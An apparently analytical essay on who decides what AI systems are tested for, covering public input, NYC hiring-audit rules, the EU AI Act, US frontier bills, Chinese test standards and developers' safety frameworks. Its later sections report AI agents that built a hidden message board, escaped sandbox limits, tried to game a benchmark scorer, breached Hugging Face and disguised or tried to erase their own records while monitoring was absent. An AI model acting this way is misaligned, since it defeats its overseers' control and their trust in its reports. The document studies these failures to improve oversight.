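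None of these three exercises has been shown to change a test that a developer or regulator ran. The 2023 project affected the training of an experimental model. In California, an executive order tells state departments to incorporate the findings "to the extent practicable" (Cosio Moreno and Krumrei, 2026, *California wants to hear from you*). The order leaves the departments wide discretion and does not bind developers. Evaluators may have picked up ideas from the public informally, without leaving a record. For now, the case for letting the public choose what gets tested rests more on principle than on a track record.

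### Should the public set the targets?

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Choosing a target property, and the threshold that triggers action, means deciding which harms matter most.
2. Technical expertise does not entitle anyone to make that decision on other people's behalf.
3. People who bear the risks of a decision should have a say in it, and the public bears the risks of AI, often without having chosen to use it.
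4. The public can form views on these questions that are stable and informed enough to act on.
5. So the public should set the targets.

The dispute over COMPAS is good evidence for the first premise, since statistical skill could not establish which group's errors were more acceptable. The third premise has a gap, because people can have a say in a decision without having the final word. A patient who has a say in their treatment, for example, does not usually choose the dose. But most of the objections are to the fourth premise.

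Public opinion on AI is unstable. In Politico's September 2026 poll, 63% of Americans said AI could destroy humanity, as Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* reports. Three months earlier, 27% had called extinction "likely" in The Argument's poll. Some of the difference comes from the wording. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) breaks down the 63%: 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Without the moderate group, the figure is 37%, much closer to The Argument's. The news may explain some of the rest, because current and former Anthropic employees had just warned publicly that AI could kill everyone.

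Opinion on simpler questions changes much less. Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked whether government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI, and 65% answered "too little" in February and March, compared with 68% in June and July. People seem to know roughly how cautious they want government to be, but seem much less sure how likely a particular disaster is. That is a reason to ask the public how cautious government should be and leave estimates of the probability of disasters to specialists.

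Framing is a more serious problem, because whoever writes the list of options largely determines the result. Giving people arguments on both sides before they decide, as the Maryland questionnaire did, reduces the effect, and so does letting them add options, as in the 2023 project. Neither method removes the organiser's influence, since someone still has to pick the topic and summarise the answers. The Maryland respondents also seem to have noticed the danger. Of the five arguments against testing, the one the most people found convincing (69%) was that federal officials could insert their own bias into the tests.

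Majorities may also neglect minorities. If people vote on which harms to test for, a fault that affects only blind users will rank near the bottom, however serious it is for them. Supporters of public choice can reply that some protections, such as the right not to face discrimination, should not depend on a vote. They can also give affected groups their own role. Kalkar and colleagues point to a proposal by one of them, Gabriella Waters, for testing whether AI tools are accessible. Disabled people and disability rights advocates would join the red teams, which deliberately try to make a system fail, and testers would try the tools in homes, workplaces and public spaces. This would find faults that polls and laboratory tests would miss.

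A final objection is that people cannot ask for tests of dangers they have never heard of. A resident of Fresno, for example, is unlikely to propose testing whether a model behaves well only because it has detected that it is being tested. Experts therefore need to suggest such tests, but the public can still judge how important they are. Once an expert explains test evasion, someone who had never heard of it can say how much it matters compared with biased loan decisions. Experts also have blind spots. Kalkar and colleagues cite research which found that many evaluators share social networks and "similar schools of thought" about AI risk with the staff of the companies they evaluate.

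The argument therefore only partly supports its conclusion. The public is in a good position to rank harms and say how much caution it wants, but specialists and affected groups are better at finding which properties need testing. Developers can also ignore a ranking from a poll or citizens' forum unless a law or regulator requires them to run the tests.

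## How law and regulators fix the property to be tested

Laws that require testing differ in how much of the test they specify. New York City's rules for hiring software give the formula that auditors must use. The EU's AI Act names properties such as accuracy and robustness, but leaves much of the measurement to standards bodies. American laws on the most advanced models define a harm, catastrophic risk, and leave developers or outside verifiers to decide which model properties could cause it and how to test for them.

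### A formula for hiring software

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* allows employers to use automated software to screen candidates for a job or promotion in the city only if an independent auditor has checked the software for bias within the past year. Employers must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates who live in the city about the software at least ten business days before using it.

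The statute requires auditors to test for disparate impact by sex, race and ethnicity, which means checking whether a practice works out worse for one group than for another, intentionally or not. Under a rule that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) adopted in 2023, auditors calculate an impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate (the share of its members that the software selects) divided by the rate of the most selected group. If the software selects 50% of white applicants, the most selected group, and 30% of Black applicants, the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.30/0.50 = 0.6. Auditors calculate the ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination, such as Asian women.

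Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. Federal hiring guidelines generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule, but the city did not adopt it. DCWP's guidance to employers confirms that the law "does not require any specific actions based on the results". Under this law, an employer with a ratio of 0.6 can publish it and keep using the software, though federal, state and city anti-discrimination laws still apply.

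The rule contains a sample audit of 2,571 applicants. Women's ratio is 0.979, and no racial group falls below 0.84. Among combinations of race and sex, only Native American women are below 0.8, at 0.789. The software selected seven of the 17 Native American women, and selecting one more would have raised their ratio to 0.90. The rule lets auditors leave out the ratio of any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, provided they justify the omission and still report the group's numbers. So the auditor could have left out the only ratio below 0.8. The exemption is a reasonable precaution against statistical noise, but it means the measure protects the smallest groups least.

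For software that scores candidates, the rule replaces the selection rate with the share of each group scoring above the median. This can miss a large disparity. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The published impact ratio would be 1, even if the employer interviewed only the top 20 and 18 of those were men. Women would then be one ninth as likely as men to get an interview.

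The impact ratio compares only results and does not account for whether the groups were equally qualified. It is therefore a different notion of fairness from the two in the COMPAS dispute, and the city chose it for every employer the law covers. The city also chose which groups to protect, and Local Law 144 does not require auditors to check for bias against older applicants. In 2023 the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission settled its first case about hiring software, which had automatically screened out older applicants.

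### Few published audits and weak enforcement

Few employers have published an audit. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023, spending up to half an hour on each, as a determined job seeker might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates.

The other 373 employers had not necessarily broken the law. It covers software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that says it gives the software's score and an interview equal weight is not covered, and outsiders cannot easily check this. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The researchers coined the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders cannot tell whether an employer that shows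 no sign of complying is breaking the law.

The published results may also be better than usual. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the study were below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, if not most, hiring tools on the market fall below that level. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Those clients may be acting rationally, because the researchers put the maximum fine at $547,500 a year, whereas a low ratio on a company's own website could help someone win a much more expensive discrimination case.

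Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, examined all 116 audits they could find from the law's first 16 months. They found that 53% had at least one ratio below 0.8. This result conflicts less with the earlier study than it appears to, because a single audit can contain more than a dozen ratios and only one has to be low for the audit to be counted.

They also found that auditors had interpreted the formula differently. The ratio cannot exceed 1 by definition, but 54% of the audits had at least one that did, generally because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. The rule allows artificial test data when an employer has too little real data. In one case the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, so the audit could not have revealed anything about the software.

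Missing data was a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their sex or race. Suppose the software selected five of the ten applicants known to belong to one group, and the race of 20 others is unknown. If all 20 belonged to that group, its true selection rate could be as low as 17% (5 out of 30) if the software rejected them all, or as high as 83% (25 out of 30) if it selected them all. Gerchick and colleagues used this method to calculate that 70% of the ratios could really be below 0.8. They concede that the missing applicants are unlikely to all come from one group. If the missing applicants resemble the known ones, the figure falls to 28%.

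The city did little to correct any of this. The New York State Comptroller audited DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and found it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCWP reviewed 32 published bias audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. DCWP relied on complaints to find violations, but when the Comptroller's staff called the city's hotline to complain about hiring software, three quarters of their calls never reached the department. Rejected candidates seldom know that software rejected them, so even a working hotline would probably have received few complaints.

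DCWP has accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It also has more money, a new data-analysis division and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use before the department asks.

Illinois deals with the same concern without prescribing a measure. Since January 2026, it has been a civil rights violation there to use AI in employment decisions if the effect is to discriminate against a protected group, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). The state also bans using zip codes as a stand-in for race or another protected trait. Connecticut will require notices instead of audits from October 2027, and evidence of anti-bias testing can count in a discrimination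 claim. Laws like these give employers a reason to test for whatever a court might treat as discrimination, not only the ratios in a city rule. But a candidate must first suspect the software and then bring a case, usually without published figures.

### Properties in the law, measures in the standards

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has strict rules for "high-risk" systems, which include software that screens job applicants or scores people for credit. Article 15 requires these systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but it doesn't specify a test or a numerical level for any of them. Robustness means, roughly, that a system keeps working despite errors or unexpected inputs.

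Even accuracy, seemingly the simplest of these properties, needs a definition. If ten patients in a thousand have cancer, a scanner that labels every patient healthy is 99% accurate but finds none of the cancers. Someone has to decide whether accuracy means the share of correct answers or the share of cancers found, and what share is high enough.

The Act leaves much of this to harmonised standards, which are technical standards that the European Commission requests from the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. If the Commission is satisfied with the result, it lists the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Regulators then presume that a developer who follows the standard meets the legal requirement it covers. A developer may prove compliance another way, but following the standard will usually be cheaper and safer.

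When the Act was still a draft, the legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius objected that this arrangement would leave value choices to private bodies with little experience of fundamental rights. Drafting a standard takes years of committee meetings. A large company can pay staff to attend them, but a patients' group usually cannot.

One defence of leaving tests to standards bodies is that legislators would do worse. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, say regulators are reluctant to prescribe tests because evaluation is highly technical, changes fast and depends on how a system is built, so a test written into law would soon be obsolete. Elected institutions also keep some control, since the Commission can reject a standard or write its own specifications.

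This is a good defence of letting committees choose measures but a weaker one of letting them choose thresholds, such as how many missed cancers a hospital should tolerate. A committee may avoid setting a threshold by writing a standard that only requires the developer to document the level it considers appropriate, which leaves the value choice to the developer. El Filali and Bedar observe that the Act already shifts the work of defining evaluation onto providers, the Act's term for developers, while experts still disagree about how to do it.

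Depending on standards has also caused delays. Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but CEN and CENELEC missed their 2025 deadline for the standards. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, sets the latest starting dates at 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

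Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them for systemic risks. Article 55 calls for "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", but again does not specify which. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, adds some detail. Developers who sign its safety chapter must assess four systemic risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; help with cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. They must also look for other risks, including risks to public health and fundamental rights. But they write their own criteria for when a risk is acceptable, and must explain those criteria to the EU's AI Office.

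### Catastrophic risk in American law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, focuses on catastrophic risk. It defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The *FRONTIER Act*, a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House in July 2026, uses the same thresholds.

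The bill counts an incident only if the model does one of three things. The first is giving someone help that is not publicly available in developing or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon. The second is carrying out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The third is evading the control of its developer or user.

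This definition excludes some large harms. If a model helped criminals steal $10,000 from each of 200,000 people in separate frauds, the $2 billion loss would not count because it did not come from a single incident. A chatbot that contributed to 60 suicides over a year would be excluded for the same reason. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage. The definition also treats all harms above its limits alike. An accident that seriously injures 51 people and an epidemic that kills 51 million both count as catastrophic, so the law does not require anyone to test for the epidemic first.

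The exclusion for public information may be the hardest part to apply. A model's answer does not count if the same information is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than an AI model. But a model might assemble a working method from twenty scientific papers that few people could have combined. The evaluator has to judge whether the papers are substantially similar to the method, and that judgment could determine whether a biological test counts as evidence of catastrophic risk.

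Numerical limits define the harm, but SB 53 mostly leaves developers to decide how much protection against it is enough. A large developer must publish and follow a framework that sets out the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model has a dangerous capability. The state can penalise a developer for breaking its own framework but not for writing a lax one. Illinois's SB 315 became law in July 2026. Kalkar and colleagues report that it will require large frontier developers to undergo annual third-party audits from 2028.

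The FRONTIER Act would go further and define acceptable mitigation. Safeguards would be adequate if the model's anticipated benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose a model is expected to save 1,000 lives a year by speeding up drug research, and there is a 1% chance each year that it will contribute to an attack that kills 50,000 people. The expected toll is 500 deaths a year, so the model passes. At 3%, the expected toll is 1,500 and it fails. It also fails at 1% if the evaluator considers a death in a mass attack three times as bad as a death from disease.

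These probabilities are as hard to estimate as those in the choice between testing for epidemics and testing fraud software. Oddly, if a model passes the test at 1%, the definition does not require a cheap safeguard that would cut the risk to 0.1%. The test also allows a more useful model to pose more danger. Some people will think that sensible, since society accepts risks from cars that it would not accept from toys. But those who benefit from faster drug research may not be those most exposed to an attack, and the definition does not specify whose benefits count.

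Several parties would share the decision about what to test. The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would write minimum requirements for developers' frameworks and for assessments. Developers would still set the risk thresholds in their frameworks. The largest developers would also have to hire a licensed verifier. To get a licence, a verifier would propose its own benchmarks, metrics and methods, and the Under Secretary would have to find every element of that plan adequate. A verifier could lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to fall short, unless it had identified the problem and recommended adequate corrections that the developer did not carry out.

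This arrangement lets methods change as the science improves, without a new vote in Congress. It also means two verifiers could get approval for different measures, and a developer could choose the verifier whose tests suited its model.

The bill also determines whose models are tested. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need a licensed verifier. "Large" developers, for which the limits are $50 million and $1 billion, would need an annual audit of whether they follow their own framework. The Under Secretary could raise these limits but not lower them. Better training methods tend to reduce the computing needed for a given capability, so dangerous models could in time fall below the computing limit.

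A few provisions come closer to naming a property of the model itself. Developers would have to report an incident in which a model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception showed that catastrophic risk had materially increased. Deception during a test designed to provoke it would not count. The duty would cover only deception that someone has noticed, and the bill sets no measure of how deceptive a model is.

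The bill would override some state law if it passed. States could no longer impose new requirements on developers for transparency, auditing or incident reporting about catastrophic risk, and the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names SB 53 and SB 315 among the laws the bill targets. States could still regulate how companies use AI, so Local Law 144 would probably survive. Catastrophe would then have a single national definition, while definitions of fairness could still vary locally. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in January 2027.

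### Political values as test targets

Whether to test for disparate impact at all has become a political dispute in the United States. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing laws against it. In December 2025, New York State expressly wrote it into its human rights law, as National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* describes. A Manhattan employer whose software has an impact ratio of 0.6 therefore faces less risk of federal enforcement than before, but at least as much risk under state law.

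The federal government has also set targets through its purchasing. In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies in memorandum M-26-04 to buy only language models that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model should answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", it should be nonpartisan and not favour "ideological dogmas". The executive order behind the memo gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of such a dogma.

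Many people who disagree about diversity policy would still want a government chatbot to be truthful and nonpartisan, but those properties are hard to measure. For instance, a tester has to decide whether a model that mentions discrimination when asked about pay gaps is reporting evidence or promoting a dogma. The memo sets no minimum score and relies mainly on contract terms and vendor documents. The example in the order strongly suggests to agencies and vendors which kind of bias to look for first. A test based on that example could miss a model that slants its answers in the other direction.

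China's rules are much more exact. Its 2023 measures on generative AI require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system. In February 2024, the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published a document explaining how to test for compliance, and a national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025. Under the 2024 document, a provider must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, including breaches of core socialist values, discrimination and privacy. Breaches of core socialist values come first, and each type of breach needs at least 50 questions. The provider must test the model on at least 1,000 questions from the bank, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.

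Unlike Local Law 144, which sets a formula but no pass mark, the Chinese document sets a pass mark for judgments that no formula can settle, such as whether an answer harms the image of the state. That is a matter of opinion, and testers have to share the government's opinion or at least be able to predict it. Reviewers with the same training may well score answers consistently, which would make the measure reliable in Jacobs and Wallach's sense, but someone who rejects the government's view would have no reason to accept the result.

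The document also guards against a model that passes by refusing to talk about politics. The provider must keep a separate list of at least 500 questions that the model should answer, on subjects including China's political system, history and culture. The model may refuse no more than 5% of these questions.

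## Developers' own agendas and the gaps in their oversight

Where no law specifies a property to test for, developers mostly decide whether anyone tests for it. Kalkar and colleagues attribute this power to developers' control of the data, logs and model access that evaluators need. Developers state part of their agenda in safety frameworks and pursue another part through the tests they commission.

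### Which risks a developer tracks

In autumn 2023 OpenAI announced that it would track several kinds of catastrophic risk, including cybersecurity, persuasion, chemical and biological threats, and autonomy. In April 2025 it dropped persuasion. It said it would track a capability only if the risk was plausible, measurable, severe, net new (roughly, not achievable with existing tools), and either instantaneous or irremediable. It kept three categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It also left persuasion off a separate list of risks it meant to research further.

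Applying these criteria requires value judgements. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* counts harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Discrimination by hiring software is plausible and measurable, but employers discriminated long before AI, and a court can compensate a rejected applicant. Such discrimination would therefore be unlikely to qualify, however many applicants it affected. OpenAI says the high bar gives the worst risks attention in proportion to their size, and it has other safety work for lesser harms.

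The requirement that a risk be measurable is harder to defend. Although a company cannot set a sensible threshold for a risk it cannot measure, it has less reason to develop a good measure if it waits for one before tracking the risk.

Fortune (2025) reported that some safety experts praised the revision's clearer categories, while others objected to the removal of persuasion as a category. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, complained that the company no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are models given further training for a particular purpose. Five months later Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework, so two companies with similar models disagreed about whether much the same risk deserved a category.

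Legal requirements brought manipulation back onto OpenAI's agenda. The EU's Code of Practice includes it among the systemic risks that signatories must assess. In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the European and Californian rules, with sections on cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation. OpenAI describes three tiers of increasing danger for each of the first three risks but none for manipulation, where it calls its approach "exploratory". It believes that companies may best address influence operations by monitoring use after release rather than testing the model beforehand. That is partly right, since a propaganda campaign depends on fake accounts and reach as well as on persuasive text. But researchers can measure before release how far a conversation with a model shifts people's opinions. Outsiders can repeat that experiment,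 though they can't repeat OpenAI's monitoring of its own users.

OpenAI now has two frameworks with different thresholds for serious harm. The newer one sets the threshold for systemic risk at 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, so a model that contributed to 300 deaths in one incident would meet it, but would fall short of "severe harm" in the older one. The newer framework applies mainly to models that OpenAI has released. It covers models used only inside the company "in some cases", when the risk comes from a model getting around oversight. OpenAI writes in it that it "may" seek input from outside experts, but does not commit to doing so.

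### Tests that developers commission

A developer can also influence what gets tested by paying for a test. In November 2024 the research group Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. A month later OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about a quarter of them, while earlier models had solved about 2%. In January 2025 Epoch AI acknowledged that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and could see most of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI's contract had kept it from disclosing the funding until around the time of the o3 announcement, and some of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known about it. Epoch AI said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and it held some back from OpenAI to check.

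No evidence emerged that OpenAI had misused its access. Still, advanced mathematics got a well-made new benchmark partly because a developer was willing to pay for one, and people wrongly accused by fraud software have no comparable budget to fund evaluations.

By September 2026 OpenAI had also written an agenda for outsiders' safety work, with four areas to assess and seven principles. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that much of it rests on the safety case, a structured argument that a company is adequately managing the risks of an activity. A safety case consists of claims that evidence can test, and it must include its assumptions and any remaining risk. Assessors would check these arguments for training, evaluation, and use inside and outside the company. They would ask whether the evidence holds up, whether staff kept to the stated conditions,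 and whether training methods reward deception or evading restrictions. They would also test safeguards, for instance against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's rules.

The other two areas, according to Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti*, are capability tests in OpenAI's risk categories and investigations of serious misalignment incidents. The principles include agreeing on the questions in advance, using transparent methods, choosing competent and independent assessors, and giving them access in proportion to the task, within legal, security and intellectual property limits. Developers would get time to fix problems before publication and could ask for redactions.

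Assessors who worked through this list would learn much more than they could from a few days with a nearly finished model, mainly because it also covers training and internal use. But the list is OpenAI's, and its capability tests cover chemical, biological, cyber and self-improvement risks, but not persuasion, bias or privacy. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors, all of whom will work on alignment, safeguards or monitoring. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Transluce will look for omissions in OpenAI's own alignment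 tests. Goodfire, which makes tools for examining a model's internal workings, will study training runs mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

### What published evaluations cover

A 2023 study by Laura Weidinger and colleagues, cited by Kalkar and colleagues, found that most evaluations dealt with the capabilities of text models, and few examined how people interact with the models or how the models affect society. For example, an evaluator can find out whether a model gives false medical advice by asking it questions. The evaluator needs an experiment with people to learn whether patients believe the advice, and data on a whole population to learn whether it lowers vaccination rates. The cost rises steeply with each step, which probably explains some of the neglect.

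In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) scored public reporting on general-purpose models that had not yet been adapted to a particular use. The scores covered seven subjects: bias and stereotypes, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance between groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. The sample contained 186 reports that developers published at release and 248 later sources, 211 of them entirely from third parties. The researchers also interviewed staff at commercial and nonprofit developers.

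Developers' reports were sparse and often superficial, and their coverage of bias and environmental impact had declined. Third parties covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more broadly and rigorously.

The study's sampling probably exaggerates that contrast. The researchers included developers' release reports regardless of content, but they found third-party papers largely by searching for each of the seven subjects, and a paper found by searching for bias will naturally cover bias. They also kept only peer-reviewed third-party papers. The sampling does not affect the decline in developers' own reporting, which is the more worrying result. The study also measures reporting rather than testing, so a company that tests for bias but publishes nothing looks the same as one that never tests. The researchers left out joint work by developers with METR, Apollo Research and AISI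 because it concerned subjects such as biosecurity.

Third parties cannot fill every gap. A university team can test a released model for stereotypes, but only the developer can report with authority where the training data came from, what the computing cost, or how it treats content moderators. According to the interviews, developers gave these disclosures low priority unless they helped with product adoption or legal compliance.

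### What makes something an oversight gap

A company may internally check properties that published tests leave out. Many companies, especially banks, organise such checks into three lines of defence, which the Institute of Internal Auditors promoted in a 2013 paper. Operating teams manage the risks of their own work from day to day. Risk and compliance teams set the rules and monitor whether the operating teams follow them. Internal auditors examine both and report to the board, so they do not depend on the managers whose work they judge.

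At an AI developer, the researchers who launch a training run are an operating team, the safety and security staff who set conditions for the run are the risk function, and internal auditors would check whether everyone kept to the conditions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a Safety Advisory Group that may review whether the protections around a model are sufficient, and a Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit's board that oversees such decisions. Directors on a committee like this know mostly what others in the company tell them, which is why other industries give boards their own auditors.

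Oversight has a gap when whoever should be checking lacks the duty, the access or the power to act. The remedy depends on which of these is missing.

A property may be nobody's responsibility at a developer. Persuasion came close to this at OpenAI after April 2025. Nobody had to establish how persuasive a new model was before its release, but the company still restricted political uses of its models and investigated misuse, so some staff had to watch for part of the harm. Whether this is a gap depends on whether the concern is the model's persuasiveness or its use in propaganda.

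An organisation that owns an AI system may lack the data needed to evaluate it. Michigan's unemployment agency, for example, could not get data from its supplier. Mistakes there can do serious harm. Between 2013 and 2015, the state's automated system wrongly accused tens of thousands of claimants of fraud. An agency in this position has to answer for each accusation but may be unable to work out how often the software is wrong. To calculate the share of honest claimants the software accuses, the agency needs records of the people it cleared as well as those it flagged. Hiring an outside evaluator would not help unless the supplier gave the evaluator the data it had withheld from the agency. Kalkar and colleagues observe that organisations using AI built by others rarely have the information they would need from the developer to evaluate it.

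Audit findings may also have no consequences. New York City's hiring law allows this because it sets no pass mark, and a second audit would not change that.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. An agent here is a copy of a model that works through a task by itself, using tools such as a command line. OpenAI was supposed to keep these agents isolated from each other and from the internet.

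OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that, during training, agents worked in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) but could fetch software packages from an internal server called Artifactory. On 12 May an agent left a note on that server asking other agents for a missing file. By 26 May an agent had found a way to make the server contact the internet on its behalf, and agents passed such methods on to each other. On 4 July their heavy use caused the server to fail. OpenAI's security team opened an incident, blocked a known weakness, and rebuilt the server, which wiped the agents' message board. The team did not realise the board's importance. The tests resumed, and by 8 July the agents had a new board.

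Most of the agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark that asks models to exploit a specified software weakness and retrieve a hidden string, or flag. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. Stuck agents looked for ways to cheat. They worked out how to generate the flags, but wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had got them. On 11 July they broke into Hugging Face's servers, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

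Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. An OpenAI security alert led to an investigation on 19 July, and OpenAI connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible.

This happened partly because nobody was monitoring the activity. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release was mainly responsible. OpenAI used software to check models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour in many large training runs and most of its staff's coding agents, but not in these evaluations. It had also reduced the models' safeguards to see what the models could do. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that monitoring had not covered all runs in which models used tools. Outside testers also found that some training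 runs were unmonitored.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI had tuned its monitoring methods with this incident in mind before making the estimate, and the monitors it had in early July might have done worse.

OpenAI had also received a warning. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on 10 August that staff had not noticed the agents' behaviour for weeks. According to OpenAI's fuller account sixteen days later, however, an internal team had seen message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the people leading the July response did not know about the board or understand what the agents' communication meant. Since a team had noticed the behaviour, OpenAI needed rules about who must be told of such a finding and who can stop a run, more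 than it needed better detection. The company has since promised those rules. For the most severe alerts, it now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

### Six days inside OpenAI

OpenAI reviewed the incident with oversight from its Safety and Security Committee (OpenAI, 2026) and brought in the security company CrowdStrike. On 29 July it also agreed to let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, study the agents' behaviour. The researchers took no payment but used about $400,000 in free credits for OpenAI's models. OpenAI had planned for them to spend two days on its premises but invited them back twice, for a total of six days.

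Wijk and colleagues agreed with OpenAI on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed anything, how they collaborated and whether ExploitGym itself had contributed. OpenAI added the last question. It also set the period as 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the warning in late May and the agents' later takeover of an OpenAI research cluster. The researchers could not examine whether safeguards had worked, how far the compromise had spread or whether OpenAI's planned fixes were adequate. How the behaviour arose in training was also out of scope, although METR had called for independent investigations of the root causes of such incidents.

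Within those limits, the researchers found that agents recognised the attack was outside their task and joined it anyway. Agents also tried to find ways to fake or erase their own records, and about 7% of the transcripts contained commands that agents had successfully disguised, all in small experiments. The researchers had more than a thousand very long transcripts and too little time to read them, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, to analyse them. They caught it making errors and being too charitable to the agents it was studying. They saw no specific case of it lying, but could not rule it out.

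The breach changed what people wanted outsiders to examine. Evaluators had mostly tested models shortly before release, which would not have covered a model that OpenAI never meant to release. The released product would also have been a poor guide, because OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when it runs with the instructions and software that ChatGPT's customers get. In September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) published a letter to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that cited reports of restrictions on independent auditing of the failures. The same month, Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access", and OpenAI included training and internal deployment in its list of areas to assess. California sued the company in November, alleging that the breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, a figure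 no court has yet tested.

### Should outsiders go where internal oversight is weakest?

An outside evaluator who repeats a developer's best tests adds little, so weak oversight by the developer is a good reason to send evaluators to an area, but the choice also requires a judgement about which harms matter most. Suppose a model has ten serious faults in biology and ten in how it behaves on internal systems, and the developer finds nine of the biology faults but only two of the others. An outside team that catches half of what remains will find, on average, half a fault in biology or four on internal systems. If a biology fault is ten times as bad, however, the team prevents slightly more harm by working on biology.

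The main objection is that outsiders see only the gaps the developer shows them, since usually only the developer knows where its oversight is weakest. OpenAI chose the dates of the July investigation, and the public learned of the May warning from OpenAI's report, not from the outsiders'. Staff can point outsiders towards problems that managers have missed. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that employees "help you find your blind spots", and criticised OpenAI's new programme because few assessors seem able to talk to them.

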